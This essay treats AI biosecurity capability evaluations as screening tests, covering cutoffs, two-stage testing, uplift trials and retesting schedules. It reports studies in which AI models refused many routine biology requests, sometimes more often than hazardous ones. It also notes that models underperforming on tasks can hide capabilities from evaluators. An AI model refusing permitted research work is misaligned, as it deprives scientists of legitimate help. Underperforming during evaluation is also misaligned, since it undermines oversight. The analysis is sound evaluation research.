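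No model could have reached the upper line in that trial, a ratio of 5. The internet group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with the model would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative version of the line, a gap of 80 percentage points, was also out of reach because the largest possible gap was 75. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave it in doubt, but it couldn't show that a model had crossed the upper line.

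Scoring rules can also shift a cutoff. On the virology tasks, Anthropic credited the models with their best results from five attempts. On a test of creative biology, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average but 0.81 if graders took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average there because an attacker couldn't tell which answers were right. Both choices are defensible, but a cutoff of 0.80 is not well defined unless the developer also fixes the number of attempts.

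Anthropic released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards, and *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company hadn't determined whether the model required them. Its policy called for stronger safeguards unless it could show that a model was sufficiently far below the capability threshold, which in practice is a low action threshold. Anthropic didn't publish a probability or say how bad it considered each kind of error, but the decision is easy to defend without those figures. If the chance that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold was one in five, the safeguards were worthwhile as long as a miss was more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

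Anthropic had also limited the drawbacks of a false alarm. The classifiers covered a narrow range of information and needed only moderate extra computing power, and Anthropic exempted some users from them. The company could practise using the safeguards before they became essential, and remove them if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

Sonnet 4 was the harder case because it fell in the middle zone on both virology tasks. Anthropic released it without ASL-3 safeguards because it was clearly weaker than Opus 4 in the experts' tests and gave less uplift. The uplift trial may slightly understate Sonnet 4's effect, since it used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable.

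### ChatGPT Agent

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, though it said in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI compared the scores of ChatGPT Agent and other models with several human baselines, and whether a model is flagged depends on which baseline is the cutoff. On questions about tacit knowledge, which people pick up in the laboratory and seldom write down, all the models beat the 80th percentile of PhD experts (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus score (80%). On virology troubleshooting, every model beat the human average of 40%, so a developer using that cutoff would have flagged even the much older GPT-4o. On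 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, ChatGPT Agent did better than the other models but scored below the median expert's 42%, and would have been cleared if that were the cutoff.

The scores also gave little reason to treat the new model differently from its predecessor, o3. SecureBio tried it on ten very difficult questions that depend on searching the literature. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. But it failed on 15 hard virology questions, as o3 had. Seven experts who spent several hours with it found that it could save a trained researcher days of work. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months and thousands of dollars.

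OpenAI based its decision largely on the trend. Its earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model to the threshold even if none looked important alone. In screening terms, OpenAI had raised its estimate of the base rate, so scores low enough to clear earlier models were no longer low enough to clear a new one.

OpenAI soon made the same treatment routine, applying it to gpt-5-thinking, again without definitive evidence. In 2026, it extended High status in both biology and cybersecurity to GPT-5.5 Instant, the first Instant model to receive it. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had previously argued that its systems were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities, but was now arguing that they were safe because of their safeguards. Once a developer argues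 from safeguards, missed attacks depend on how well those safeguards work, and a more accurate capability test would mainly help by showing when they are unnecessary.

Both alarms may have been false. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that AI models often gave novices incorrect advice in a 2025 laboratory trial. But false alarms wouldn't make the decisions wrong. With an action threshold of 2%, a developer should apply safeguards to a model that has a 5% chance of being harmful, even though nearly all such alarms will be false.

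### The case for fixed lines

Anthropic and OpenAI both used judgement as well as scores. A developer can instead draw the same lines for every model and act on them. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) does this with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is suitable for routine release with monitoring. A model between the yellow and red lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or release.

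The lab assessed 18 models and found none over a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research either, but most did for persuasion and manipulation. For biology and chemistry, the lab couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, so even with fixed lines, it had much the same uncertainty as Anthropic had about Opus 4.

Fixed cutoffs make it easier to compare companies and harder for a developer to make an exception for a product it wants to release. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds that allow for uncertainty, so that developers can tell when they are getting close. However, a single cutoff can be best for every model only if the base rates and the consequences of errors are similar, and these 18 models were very different. They ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and some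 were open models that anyone could download, while others were available only through their developers. A fixed cutoff is probably most useful as an upper limit. Any model above it would get safeguards automatically, and developers could set lower cutoffs for riskier models.

### What false alarms cost scientists

When an evaluation wrongly flags a model, the developer switches on filters that hinder scientists. These filters are also screening tests, but they screen requests instead of models, and their false positives are legitimate requests that get blocked. If the model couldn't have helped an attacker anyway, blocking those requests hinders scientists without preventing any harm.

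Some 2026 evidence suggests that filters block a lot of legitimate work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 tasks with a hidden hazard, such as a request to produce a protein that the attached file reveals to be a toxin. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

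On a ROC curve, that would put them below the diagonal, which is worse than chance. But the tasks were an unusually hard sample. The routine ones were full of alarming words such as "pathogen", and the researchers had written the hazardous ones to avoid them. Most refusals came from filters that acted before the model could reason about the request, and Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters were reacting to surface language. The lead authors work for biotechnology companies and have first-hand experience of the problem. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, one of them, Patrick Boyle, describes using frontier AI for bioengineering as a daily experience "of frustration".

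*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used 47 sets of three prompts that kept the task the same and changed only its target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous organism, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the harmless prompts, while its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 77%. Both refused every prompt in the most dangerous group, so on this test the stricter filter produced more false positives without catching any more of the most dangerous prompts. Youden's index fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

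xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best Youden's index, at 0.79. It refused 3% of the harmless prompts and 82% of the most dangerous ones. Whether this is better than Opus 4.6 depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common dangerous requests are. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), Grok's behaviour would be better unless answering a dangerous request was more than about 1,650 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That might well be true of serious help with a pandemic pathogen. But the dangerous prompts described legitimate research, so some of Grok's answers may not have been mistakes. On 15 separate prompts that asked for help with something plainly harmful, both models refused every time.

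Other studies found much less over-refusal. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, almost all of the 52 models answered nearly all of 144 harmless biology prompts. The most restrictive model answered 75%, and the mistaken refusals were mostly of questions close to dangerous topics. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, a newer model, answered 97.2% of the same kind of prompts, and the comparison models answered between 97.7% and 100%.

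The results probably differ because the studies covered different kinds of work. Even within *RefusalBench*, Anthropic's models refused 10% of harmless prompts about predicting a protein's structure but 84% of those about designing enzymes. A student asking questions may rarely notice filters that a professional protein designer runs into constantly. All these studies count refusals, not how much research the refusals delayed or prevented, so they give only a rough idea of the harm a false alarm does.

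Some scientists avoid the filters by switching models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test with a question about removing human cells from patient samples before genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. The older Opus 5 and several open models answered, and a molecular biologist rated the best open models' answers above Opus 5's. When scientists can easily switch models, a false alarm is less harmful, but attackers can switch too, so a correct alarm is also less useful. SecureBio estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones.

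Developers can reduce both errors by improving the filters instead of moving their cutoffs. After Google changed the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro, SecureBio found that refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, with no loss on harmless ones. Developers can also place fewer restrictions on verified researchers. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) recommends relying on research institutions' existing checks on their staff, because automated filters with many false positives are poorly suited to the job. If most legitimate users could get through, a false alarm about a model would do less harm, and the developer could justify a lower cutoff for its capability evaluations.

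### Who pays for each error

The developer chooses the cutoff, but other people bear most of the consequences. A false alarm delays the developer and reduces its sales, deprives scientists of a useful tool, and may make patients wait longer for treatments. Most of the harm from a miss would fall on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose a miss does society 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the developer bears all the harm from a false alarm and only a tenth of the harm from a miss. For the developer, a miss is then only 5 times as bad as a false alarm, so its action threshold is about 17% instead of 2%. After a positive result at a base rate of 2%, the chance of danger is 8.4%, which is high enough for the public to want safeguards but too low for a purely self-interested developer to want them.

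Developers can also be too cautious, because some of the harm from delaying research falls on other people. Gekker and colleagues add that an overly strict evaluation can lose people's trust, which matters most when a real danger appears. Still, developers have a clear commercial reason to notice false alarms, since customers complain about them, while misses draw no complaints until something goes wrong.

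Some people would object to the whole calculation because thousands of deaths can't sensibly be expressed as a multiple of delayed experiments, so any ratio between them will be arbitrary. If the ratio is high enough, the arithmetic also stops being useful. With a ratio above 392, the invented evaluation can't clear a model even at a base rate of 2%, and no realistic test could clear the models that developers now build.

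The standard reply is that any cutoff implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if no one states it. A developer that releases a model without safeguards, believing there is a 3% chance it is dangerous, has acted as if a miss were at most about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. Declining to choose a ratio doesn't avoid this judgment, since the developer still has to release the model or hold it back.

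The ratio may also be less extreme than it first appears. C_FN is the expected harm from missing a dangerous model, which is much smaller than the harm of the worst attack because most dangerous models would never lead to one. If an attack were 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and releasing the model without safeguards added a one in 1,000 chance of such an attack, the ratio would be 100.

This reply shows that developers can't avoid choosing a trade-off between research and safety, but it doesn't help them choose the right one. Wintermute and colleagues see no consensus on how much research is worth giving up for safety, and they regard the acceptable level of risk as a matter of human values. A developer's technical staff have no special authority on that. But they could publish the range of ratios for which their cutoff makes sense, along with the base rate they assumed, so scientists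 and the public could see the trade-off and dispute it.

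## Using a cheap first test and a costly second one

A developer that sets a low cutoff can remove many of the resulting false alarms by giving flagged models a slower, more accurate test before making a final decision. Clinics screen toddlers for autism this way.

### A questionnaire followed by an interview

The M-CHAT-R/F, a widely used checklist for autism in toddlers, has two stages. First, a parent answers 20 yes-or-no questions about a child aged 16 to 30 months. Each answer that suggests autism scores a point, and a total of 0 to 2 is negative. If the total is 3 to 7, someone from the clinic interviews the parent about those answers, since parents can misread a question or forget an example. If at least two of the answers still suggest autism, the child screens positive and goes to a specialist. Otherwise the child screens negative, though *M-CHAT-R* (Robins, Fein and Barton, 2009)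 advises the clinic to repeat the screen at later checkups. If the total is 8 or more, the clinic can skip the interview and refer the child immediately.

Robins and a larger team tested the two stages together in *Validation of the modified checklist for Autism in toddlers, revised with follow-up* (2014). They screened 16,071 toddlers at 18- and 24-month checkups in Connecticut and around Atlanta, and chose the cutoffs from ROC curves. Among children who were still positive after the interview and came for a full evaluation, 47.5% had autism and about 95% had some developmental delay or concern. According to the medical news site MDedge, the revised screen flagged fewer children than the original (7% rather than 9%) but found more cases of autism (67 per 10,000 children rather than 45). Because the team mostly evaluated children who had screened positive, it took later studies to show how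 many cases the screen misses.

Another study, *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers*, shows what the interview adds. Of 11,190 toddlers, 459 were positive on the questionnaire and 33 of those had autism, so 7% of the alarms were correct. The interviews reduced the positives to 105, including all 33 children with autism, which raised the share of correct alarms to 31%. The results also support skipping the interview for high scores. Of the 46 children who scored 8 or more, 20 had autism (43%), compared with 13 of the 413 in the middle range (3%).

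### How many positive tests an HIV diagnosis needs

The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended more confirming tests where the base rate is lower. For years it advised clinics to diagnose HIV after two positive results in a row where at least 5% of the people tested had the virus, and after three where fewer did. In 2019 it encouraged every country to move to three, because the share of people tested who had the virus was falling.

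Suppose each test has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, and the tests' errors are independent. If 5% of the people tested have HIV, 99.8% of those who test positive twice have it. If only one person in 1,000 has it, that figure falls to 91%, so about one in eleven people diagnosed after two positives wouldn't have the virus. A third positive test raises the figure to 99.9%.

The base rate of dangerous capabilities rises as AI models improve, so a developer needs fewer positive results before it adds safeguards and more negative results before it clears a model.

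### Combining two tests

Let s₁ and s₂ be the sensitivities of two tests, and c₁ and c₂ their specificities. If a developer acts only when both tests are positive, the combination has

sensitivity = s₁ × s₂

specificity = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂).

If the developer acts when either test is positive, it has

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)

specificity = c₁ × c₂.

Acting only when both tests are positive reduces false alarms but increases misses, and acting when either is positive does the reverse. The formulas assume that the tests' errors are independent, so the second test is no more likely to miss a dangerous model if the first test missed it, and no more likely to flag a harmless model if the first test flagged it.

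The hypothetical evaluation from earlier sections has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Suppose the developer gives the models it flags a second test, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. Among 1,000 models with a base rate of 20%, the first test flags 180 of the 200 dangerous models and 160 of the 800 harmless ones. The second test flags 153 of those 180 and 8 of those 160. A model flagged by both tests is therefore dangerous 95% of the time, compared with 53% after the first test alone. But the second test clears 27 dangerous models that the first one caught, so misses rise from 20 to 47.

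The table compares the rules, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 50, as in the previous section's table of cutoffs. It leaves out the cost of the tests.

| The developer acts when | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost of errors at a 2% base rate | Cost of errors at a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first test is positive | 90% | 80% | 296 | 1,160 |
| Both tests are positive | 76.5% | 99% | 245 | 2,358 |
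| Either test is positive | 98.5% | 76% | 250 | 342 |

At a base rate of 2%, requiring both tests to be positive and acting on either positive work about equally well. At 20%, requiring both leads to nearly seven times as much loss as acting on either, and twice as much as never running the second test. A developer that always requires a second positive before acting is therefore using a rule that works for rare conditions. But to act on either positive at the 20% base rate, the developer would have to run the expensive test on all 660 models that the first test cleared.

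A model that the first test flags and the second clears is still fairly likely to be dangerous. At a 20% base rate, there are 179 such models, and 27 of them (15%) have the capability, so the two results together barely change the developer's initial estimate. If its action threshold is 2%, it should keep the safeguards in place, and it could remove them only if the second test had a sensitivity of about 98%. At a base rate of 2%, the chance of danger after the same two results is 1.4%, which is low enough to remove the safeguards. At a base rate of 60%, it is 52%. HIV clinics don't treat a second negative as final either. If someone's results remain in conflict, the WHO advises recording them as inconclusive and testing again two weeks later.

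### Benchmarks first, then experts and trials

AI developers already test in two stages, though they rarely describe it that way. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, starts with cheap automated benchmarks of general ability and of dangerous subjects. A model goes on to more intensive evaluations if it reaches the cutoff on any one benchmark or has had special training on chemical or biological data. METR leaves the cutoffs blank but says those for dangerous subjects should be well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. Because one high score is enough, this stage should miss very few dangerous models and raise many false alarms, which suits a first test.

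For the second stage, METR suggests giving non-experts safe tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a weapon, and comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The developer can also look for a task that any dangerous model could do, and show that its own model can't do it. This is convincing only if the developer tries as hard to get the model to succeed as an attacker with full access would, including by retraining it to attempt harmful tasks.

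Developers who follow the template also publish two sets of scores, which resemble the two cutoffs on the autism questionnaire. If a model scores below the "early warning thresholds", the developer is confident that it lacks the dangerous capability. The "hazardous capability indicators" are the scores the developer would expect from a model that has the capability. A model that scores between the two needs a closer look, like a child who scores 3 to 7. A model that scores above both could get safeguards immediately, just as a child who scores 8 can go straight to a specialist.

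Google's early warning alerts are also first-stage tests, since they lead to a closer assessment rather than a final decision. Anthropic is less strict about the order. For its most capable models, it runs automated tests, expert red teaming and sometimes uplift trials before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that the company may leave out uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its assessment. This is sensible if the company correctly judges which models those are, but if it underestimates a model, there will be no uplift trial to correct the mistake.

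The red teaming of Mythos 5.1 shows why it matters who takes part in the second stage. The experts found order-of-magnitude errors and made-up figures in the model's advice, and Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these mistakes. Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to try to design a dangerous agent. Their plans were only marginally feasible, and they needed their own specialist knowledge to get useful answers. An expert can therefore get more out of a model than a novice can, so a test with experts may overstate the danger from novices.

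### What the uplift trials found

Three reports describe trials much larger than the ones Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) had people with little training write attack plans, with and without a model that Amazon was testing before release.

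| Trial | Participants | Task | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Ratio of 0.79; 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of problems, taking up to 13 hours | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87 |
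| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | Material uplift for radiological weapons only | Experts estimated whether the plans would work; nobody carried them out |

The laboratory trial closely resembles the test that Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, called for in 2024. Participants had at most two weeks' experience of this kind of work. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. Half could use the leading models of mid-2025 without the usual safety classifiers, and the other half had only the internet.

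Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled a novice's odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. These chances are the trial's statistical power, which is also its sensitivity as a screening test.

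With that sensitivity, a negative result is only weak evidence that a model isn't dangerous. Suppose the hypothetical evaluation has flagged a model at a base rate of 20%, so the chance that it is dangerous is 53%. Suppose also that such a trial finds uplift 5% of the time when there is none. If "dangerous" means doubling a novice's odds, a negative trial lowers the chance of danger only to 43%. If it means tripling the odds, the chance falls to 24%.

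The trial is more informative about partial progress. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them grew cells reliably, compared with 55% of those without it. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the planned one. It still suggests that mid-2025 models are unlikely to have a very large effect and quite likely to have a modest one.

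Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain with models of roughly the same generation, so most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The problems in the computer trial also came from benchmarks, including the virology exam that Anthropic uses. The trial therefore shows that novices can use a model to answer benchmark questions, but not that they could make anything.

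Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the participants' notebooks and found that novices failed in the laboratory partly because of bad advice, not just a lack of manual skill. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them finished. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had tried a combination and method that could work, so as many as 41% of those who started correctly may have succeeded. The models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

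In the Amazon trial, the first test raised alarms, most of which the second didn't confirm. Experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model's assistance as expert-level, depending on the type of weapon. The cutoff was 10%, so the first test flagged all four types. Only radiological weapons met the stricter threshold for material uplift, which required a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale. After Amazon changed the model's training and filters, a retest found that the model no longer exceeded the limits.

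Gupta and colleagues required that gain in two comparisons. One compared people who wrote a plan with the model from the start with people who had only the internet. The other tested whether people could use the model to improve a plan they had written without it. Requiring both makes sense because the people revising their plans also had an extra day, and no group revised without the model, so some of their improvement may have come from the extra time. But an attacker needs only one kind of help, and a model that was very good at starting plans but poor at improving them would pass. This is a realistic possibility, since in at least one domain the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions.

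Some developers compare their model with another model instead of the internet. Reflection ran a small trial of whether its model Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the study as not statistically significant, and Reflection's laboratory trials were still at an early stage. The comparison measures how much the release adds to existing danger, which matters for the decision to release. It doesn't measure whether the model has crossed a threshold, since two equally dangerous models would show no difference.

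### When both stages fail in the same way

A second test is most useful when its weaknesses differ from those of the first. Suppose a developer runs both invented tests on every model, and 20% of the models are dangerous. If the tests' errors are independent, a model that passes both has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. If the second test misses every dangerous model that the first one misses, the chance is about 3%, no lower than after the first test alone.

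Weak elicitation can cause both stages to miss the same capability. As with Mythos 5, Anthropic used an early version of Mythos 5.1 for the red teaming and for several automated test scores, and that version also refused or underperformed on some biology tasks. If that behavior hid a capability, neither stage would have revealed it.

Adding people to a test doesn't necessarily improve elicitation. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem. People who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, so telling novices to use it more might not have helped. A developer could train participants for longer or pair them with people who are good at using models, as Anthropic did in its crop exercise. That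 would make a miss less likely, but the participants would be less like ordinary novices.

False alarms can overlap too. A model with textbook knowledge might do well on a biology exam and also write plans that impress graders, even if nobody could follow them in a laboratory. In the invented example, if the first test also flags every harmless model that the second test flags, two positive results are right only 79% of the time instead of 95%. HIV clinics try to avoid this problem by using tests made in different ways, so that the cause of a false positive on one is less likely to affect the next. For AI, hands-on laboratory work is a better check on a written exam than another written exercise.

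### When the second result comes too late

The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025, and its results came out the following February. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial, according to one of the trial's organisers in a post for METR (2026). Participants could use some of these as soon as they came out, so the result doesn't describe any single model. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Anthropic had the same problem with a laboratory trial it supported, because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

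A late positive result is still useful, because a stronger successor probably has the capability too. A late negative result is much less useful, because the developer still doesn't know whether this year's model has crossed the threshold that last year's didn't.

METR's post proposes running large trials separately from product releases, perhaps twice a year, to check whether the benchmarks that developers run on every model are still accurate. Finding people who can run such a trial is harder than paying for it, since the laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used biology benchmark, and including another model would have added little to that.

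A developer can also allow for the delay when it sets its first cutoff. If the second stage takes six months, the safety buffer has to cover at least six months of progress. Otherwise, after one model triggers the alert, its successor could pass the dangerous level before the developer has the second-stage result.

### Safeguards while the second test runs

After a positive first test, a developer can release the model with interim safeguards, release it without them, or hold it back until the second test is done. In the invented example with a 20% base rate, the flagged model is slightly more likely to be dangerous than not. Interim safeguards are then better than none if a miss is at least about 0.9 times as bad as a false alarm over the same period, and almost everyone would agree that it is. Even at a 2% base rate, they are worthwhile if a miss is more than 11 times as bad.

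Holding the model back makes more sense when the developer plans to publish its weights, because it can't take them back afterward. The proposal for twice-yearly trials is also less suited to that case, because it depends on the developer being able to tighten the safeguards if a trial finds a problem, and on the risk in the meantime being tolerable.

Developers also have to build interim safeguards before the alarm goes off. Recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, according to METR's post. Starting early also gives developers time to reduce the number of legitimate requests they block. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that redirected almost all biology queries to a less capable model. About two months later, it narrowed the filters and reported that they redirected queries about 85% less often in its tests. The broad filters had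 disadvantaged scientists and patients until then, but because of them Anthropic hadn't had to choose between releasing the model unprotected and not releasing it.

Anthropic kept the expanded biology safeguards for the public version of Mythos 5.1, even though it judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. That fits the arithmetic of two-stage testing, because a model that tests positive and then negative may still be over the threshold, especially when, as here, the second stage relied on a handful of experts.

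Interim safeguards risk becoming permanent without anyone deciding they should. Anthropic explains that once it has the right protections in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is reasonable for its own decision, because the answer wouldn't change what it does, but researchers would still face restrictions that might be unnecessary, and other companies and governments would have less evidence to act on. METR's template puts a time limit on one part of the process. The developer has four weeks from the start of its full evaluation to confirm that its security matches the model's capabilities. If it can't, it has to halt frontier development until it can.

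A developer could likewise decide, before the second test begins, which result would end the interim safeguards. To do so, it would need to estimate the test's sensitivity, because a negative result shouldn't be enough if the test detects a dangerous model only about a third of the time.

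## Deciding when to test again

A developer that lifts its safeguards after a negative result assumes that the result will stay true for a while. It may not, because further training and better scaffolding keep changing what a model can do, and a stronger successor is usually on the way. Paediatricians have the same problem because children keep developing after they pass a screen. They therefore test children at set ages and watch them less formally in between.

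### A schedule for growing children

The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends a general developmental screen at 9, 18 and 30 months, and a separate autism screen at 18 and 24 months. Particular delays become visible at these ages. At 9 months a doctor can spot many problems with movement, vision and hearing, but the child is too young to be late in putting words together. By 18 months most children walk and say a few words, so delays in speech begin to show. By 30 months most delays in movement, language and thinking are detectable. However accurate the first screen is, it can't rule out a delay that doesn't show until later.

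At every checkup the doctor also asks whether the parents are worried, watches the child, and keeps a record of the child's progress and of risks such as premature birth. The Academy calls this surveillance. If something causes concern, the doctor screens the child right away instead of waiting for the next scheduled screening. Doctors need both methods because their impressions miss many delays and the general screens are up to a year apart.

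Some cases still emerge between screens. For example, some toddlers with autism seem to develop typically and then lose words or social skills, often in their second year. In breast cancer screening, a tumour found after a clear mammogram and before the next one is called an interval cancer, and radiologists check the earlier image for it. If the tumour was visible, the programme needs better readers. If it wasn't, it probably grew afterwards, and catching it would have required a shorter interval. A developer that keeps its old models can do much the same check by retesting last year's model with this year's elicitation to see whether the earlier test missed a capability.

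Interval cancers, which are found between scheduled screens, tend to be fast-growing. A slow tumour is detectable for years, so a scheduled screen will probably find it, but a fast one can go from undetectable to harmful between two screens. Dangerous capabilities should show the same pattern. A capability that rises slowly will set off an alert in time, but one that jumps may pass both the cutoff and the threshold between tests. If a developer's alerts have always come early enough, that may be evidence mainly about capabilities that rise slowly.

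### What makes a test due

Children can be screened at set ages because most of them develop at similar rates. AI developers have no equally reliable way to schedule tests. Their first frameworks relied mostly on effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. They also set a maximum time between tests because a model can improve without a large new training run.

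| What makes a test due | Examples | What can change without triggering a test |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A rise in effective compute of 2 times (OpenAI, 2023), 4 times (Anthropic, 2023) or 6 times (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Better scaffolding or prompting for an existing model |
| Calendar | Every three months (Anthropic, 2023), lengthened to six in 2024 | A jump soon after a test |
| Capability jump | A model or agent that goes substantially beyond earlier ones (OpenAI, 2025) | A dangerous skill that improves while general ability barely moves |

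Developers can cover most of these gaps by combining the triggers and testing as soon as any one of them is met. But frequent testing is expensive, and testers in a hurry elicit less of what a model can do, so four rushed assessments a year could miss more than two careful ones. A capability trigger also needs a quick test to detect the jump, and if that test is saturated, the developer won't know that a full assessment is due.

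### How large the safety buffer must be

The safety buffer has to cover whatever progress can happen before the next test. If a measured ability doubles every d months and tests are T months apart, the ability grows between tests by a factor of

2^(T/d).

If capability doubles every four months and tests are six months apart, a model that narrowly passes one test could be about 2.8 times (2^1.5) as capable by the next. The cutoff should therefore be no higher than about 35% of the dangerous level.

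That is the minimum. If the developer needs two more months to analyse the results and switch on safeguards, the buffer has to cover eight months of growth, a factor of 4. If testers also bring out only half the ability that a determined attacker could, the factor rises to 8, so the cutoff falls to an eighth of the dangerous level.

A larger buffer means earlier alarms, which restrict users while the model is still harmless. With steady progress and a buffer of exactly 2.8, the alarm would come between zero and six months before the ability became dangerous, and three months before on average. Most people would probably accept restrictions that early for a serious weapons risk. With a buffer of 8 and the same schedule, the alarm could come a full year early.

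The calculation is very sensitive to the pace of progress. If the ability began to double every two months instead of every four, it would grow eightfold between six-monthly tests instead of about 2.8-fold. The developer would have to test every three months to keep the same buffer. A general speed-up in AI research would therefore make the testing schedules for every other dangerous capability out of date, including those for biology and cybersecurity.

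Testing again is of little use after a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't withdraw the model. The buffer then has to cover every improvement in elicitation for as long as people use the model. If, hypothetically, better scaffolding doubled a model's useful ability every year, a model used for three years would need an eightfold buffer even without further training.

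Anthropic's 2023 policy called for testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold buffer between the compute at which a model would fail the test and the compute at which the company expected danger. A model that narrowly passed one test would therefore have about two thirds of the dangerous amount by the next. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its evaluations could not establish this buffer. It would have needed to know how test scores rise with compute and at what score danger begins. A developer can estimate how scores rise from its smaller models, but nobody had a model known to be dangerous from which to learn the score where danger begins.

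By 2025 Anthropic required only that a model under its ordinary safeguards be "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. This is more honest than setting a multiple that nobody can verify, but it gives outsiders no way to tell whether the company has left a large enough margin.

### How gaps in testing delay the alarm

Bova and colleagues model mathematically what happens when AI systems improve faster than the tests for them. In their model, evaluators estimate danger as the highest level, on a single scale, that any test detects. The model leaves out false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

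Their detection rate r(y), which they call the "test sensitivity" function, is a rate per step along the scale, not the share of dangerous models that a test flags. It is high where evaluators have many good tests and zero where they have none.

Testing can fail in two ways in this model. The first is bias, the gap between the average estimate and the system's true level. If r(y) is a constant k and the system is well above the bottom of the scale, the estimate is too low by 1/k steps on average. The second is lag, how far a system gets past a threshold before any test reveals the crossing. If r(y) is constant, lag also averages 1/k steps. If the tests catch half of the systems one step past the threshold, k is about 0.69, and bias and lag are each about 1.4 steps. At four months a step, that lag is a delay of almost six months, even if evaluators test continuously.

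Gaps in the tests make both failures worse. Suppose evaluators have no working tests between levels 5 and 8, and the threshold is at 6. As a system improves from level 5 to level 8, its estimated level doesn't change, so the underestimate grows by three levels. Evaluators can't tell that the system has crossed the threshold until it passes level 8. Saturation is a gap that starts at the hardest test and has no upper end, because the estimate can never rise above that test.

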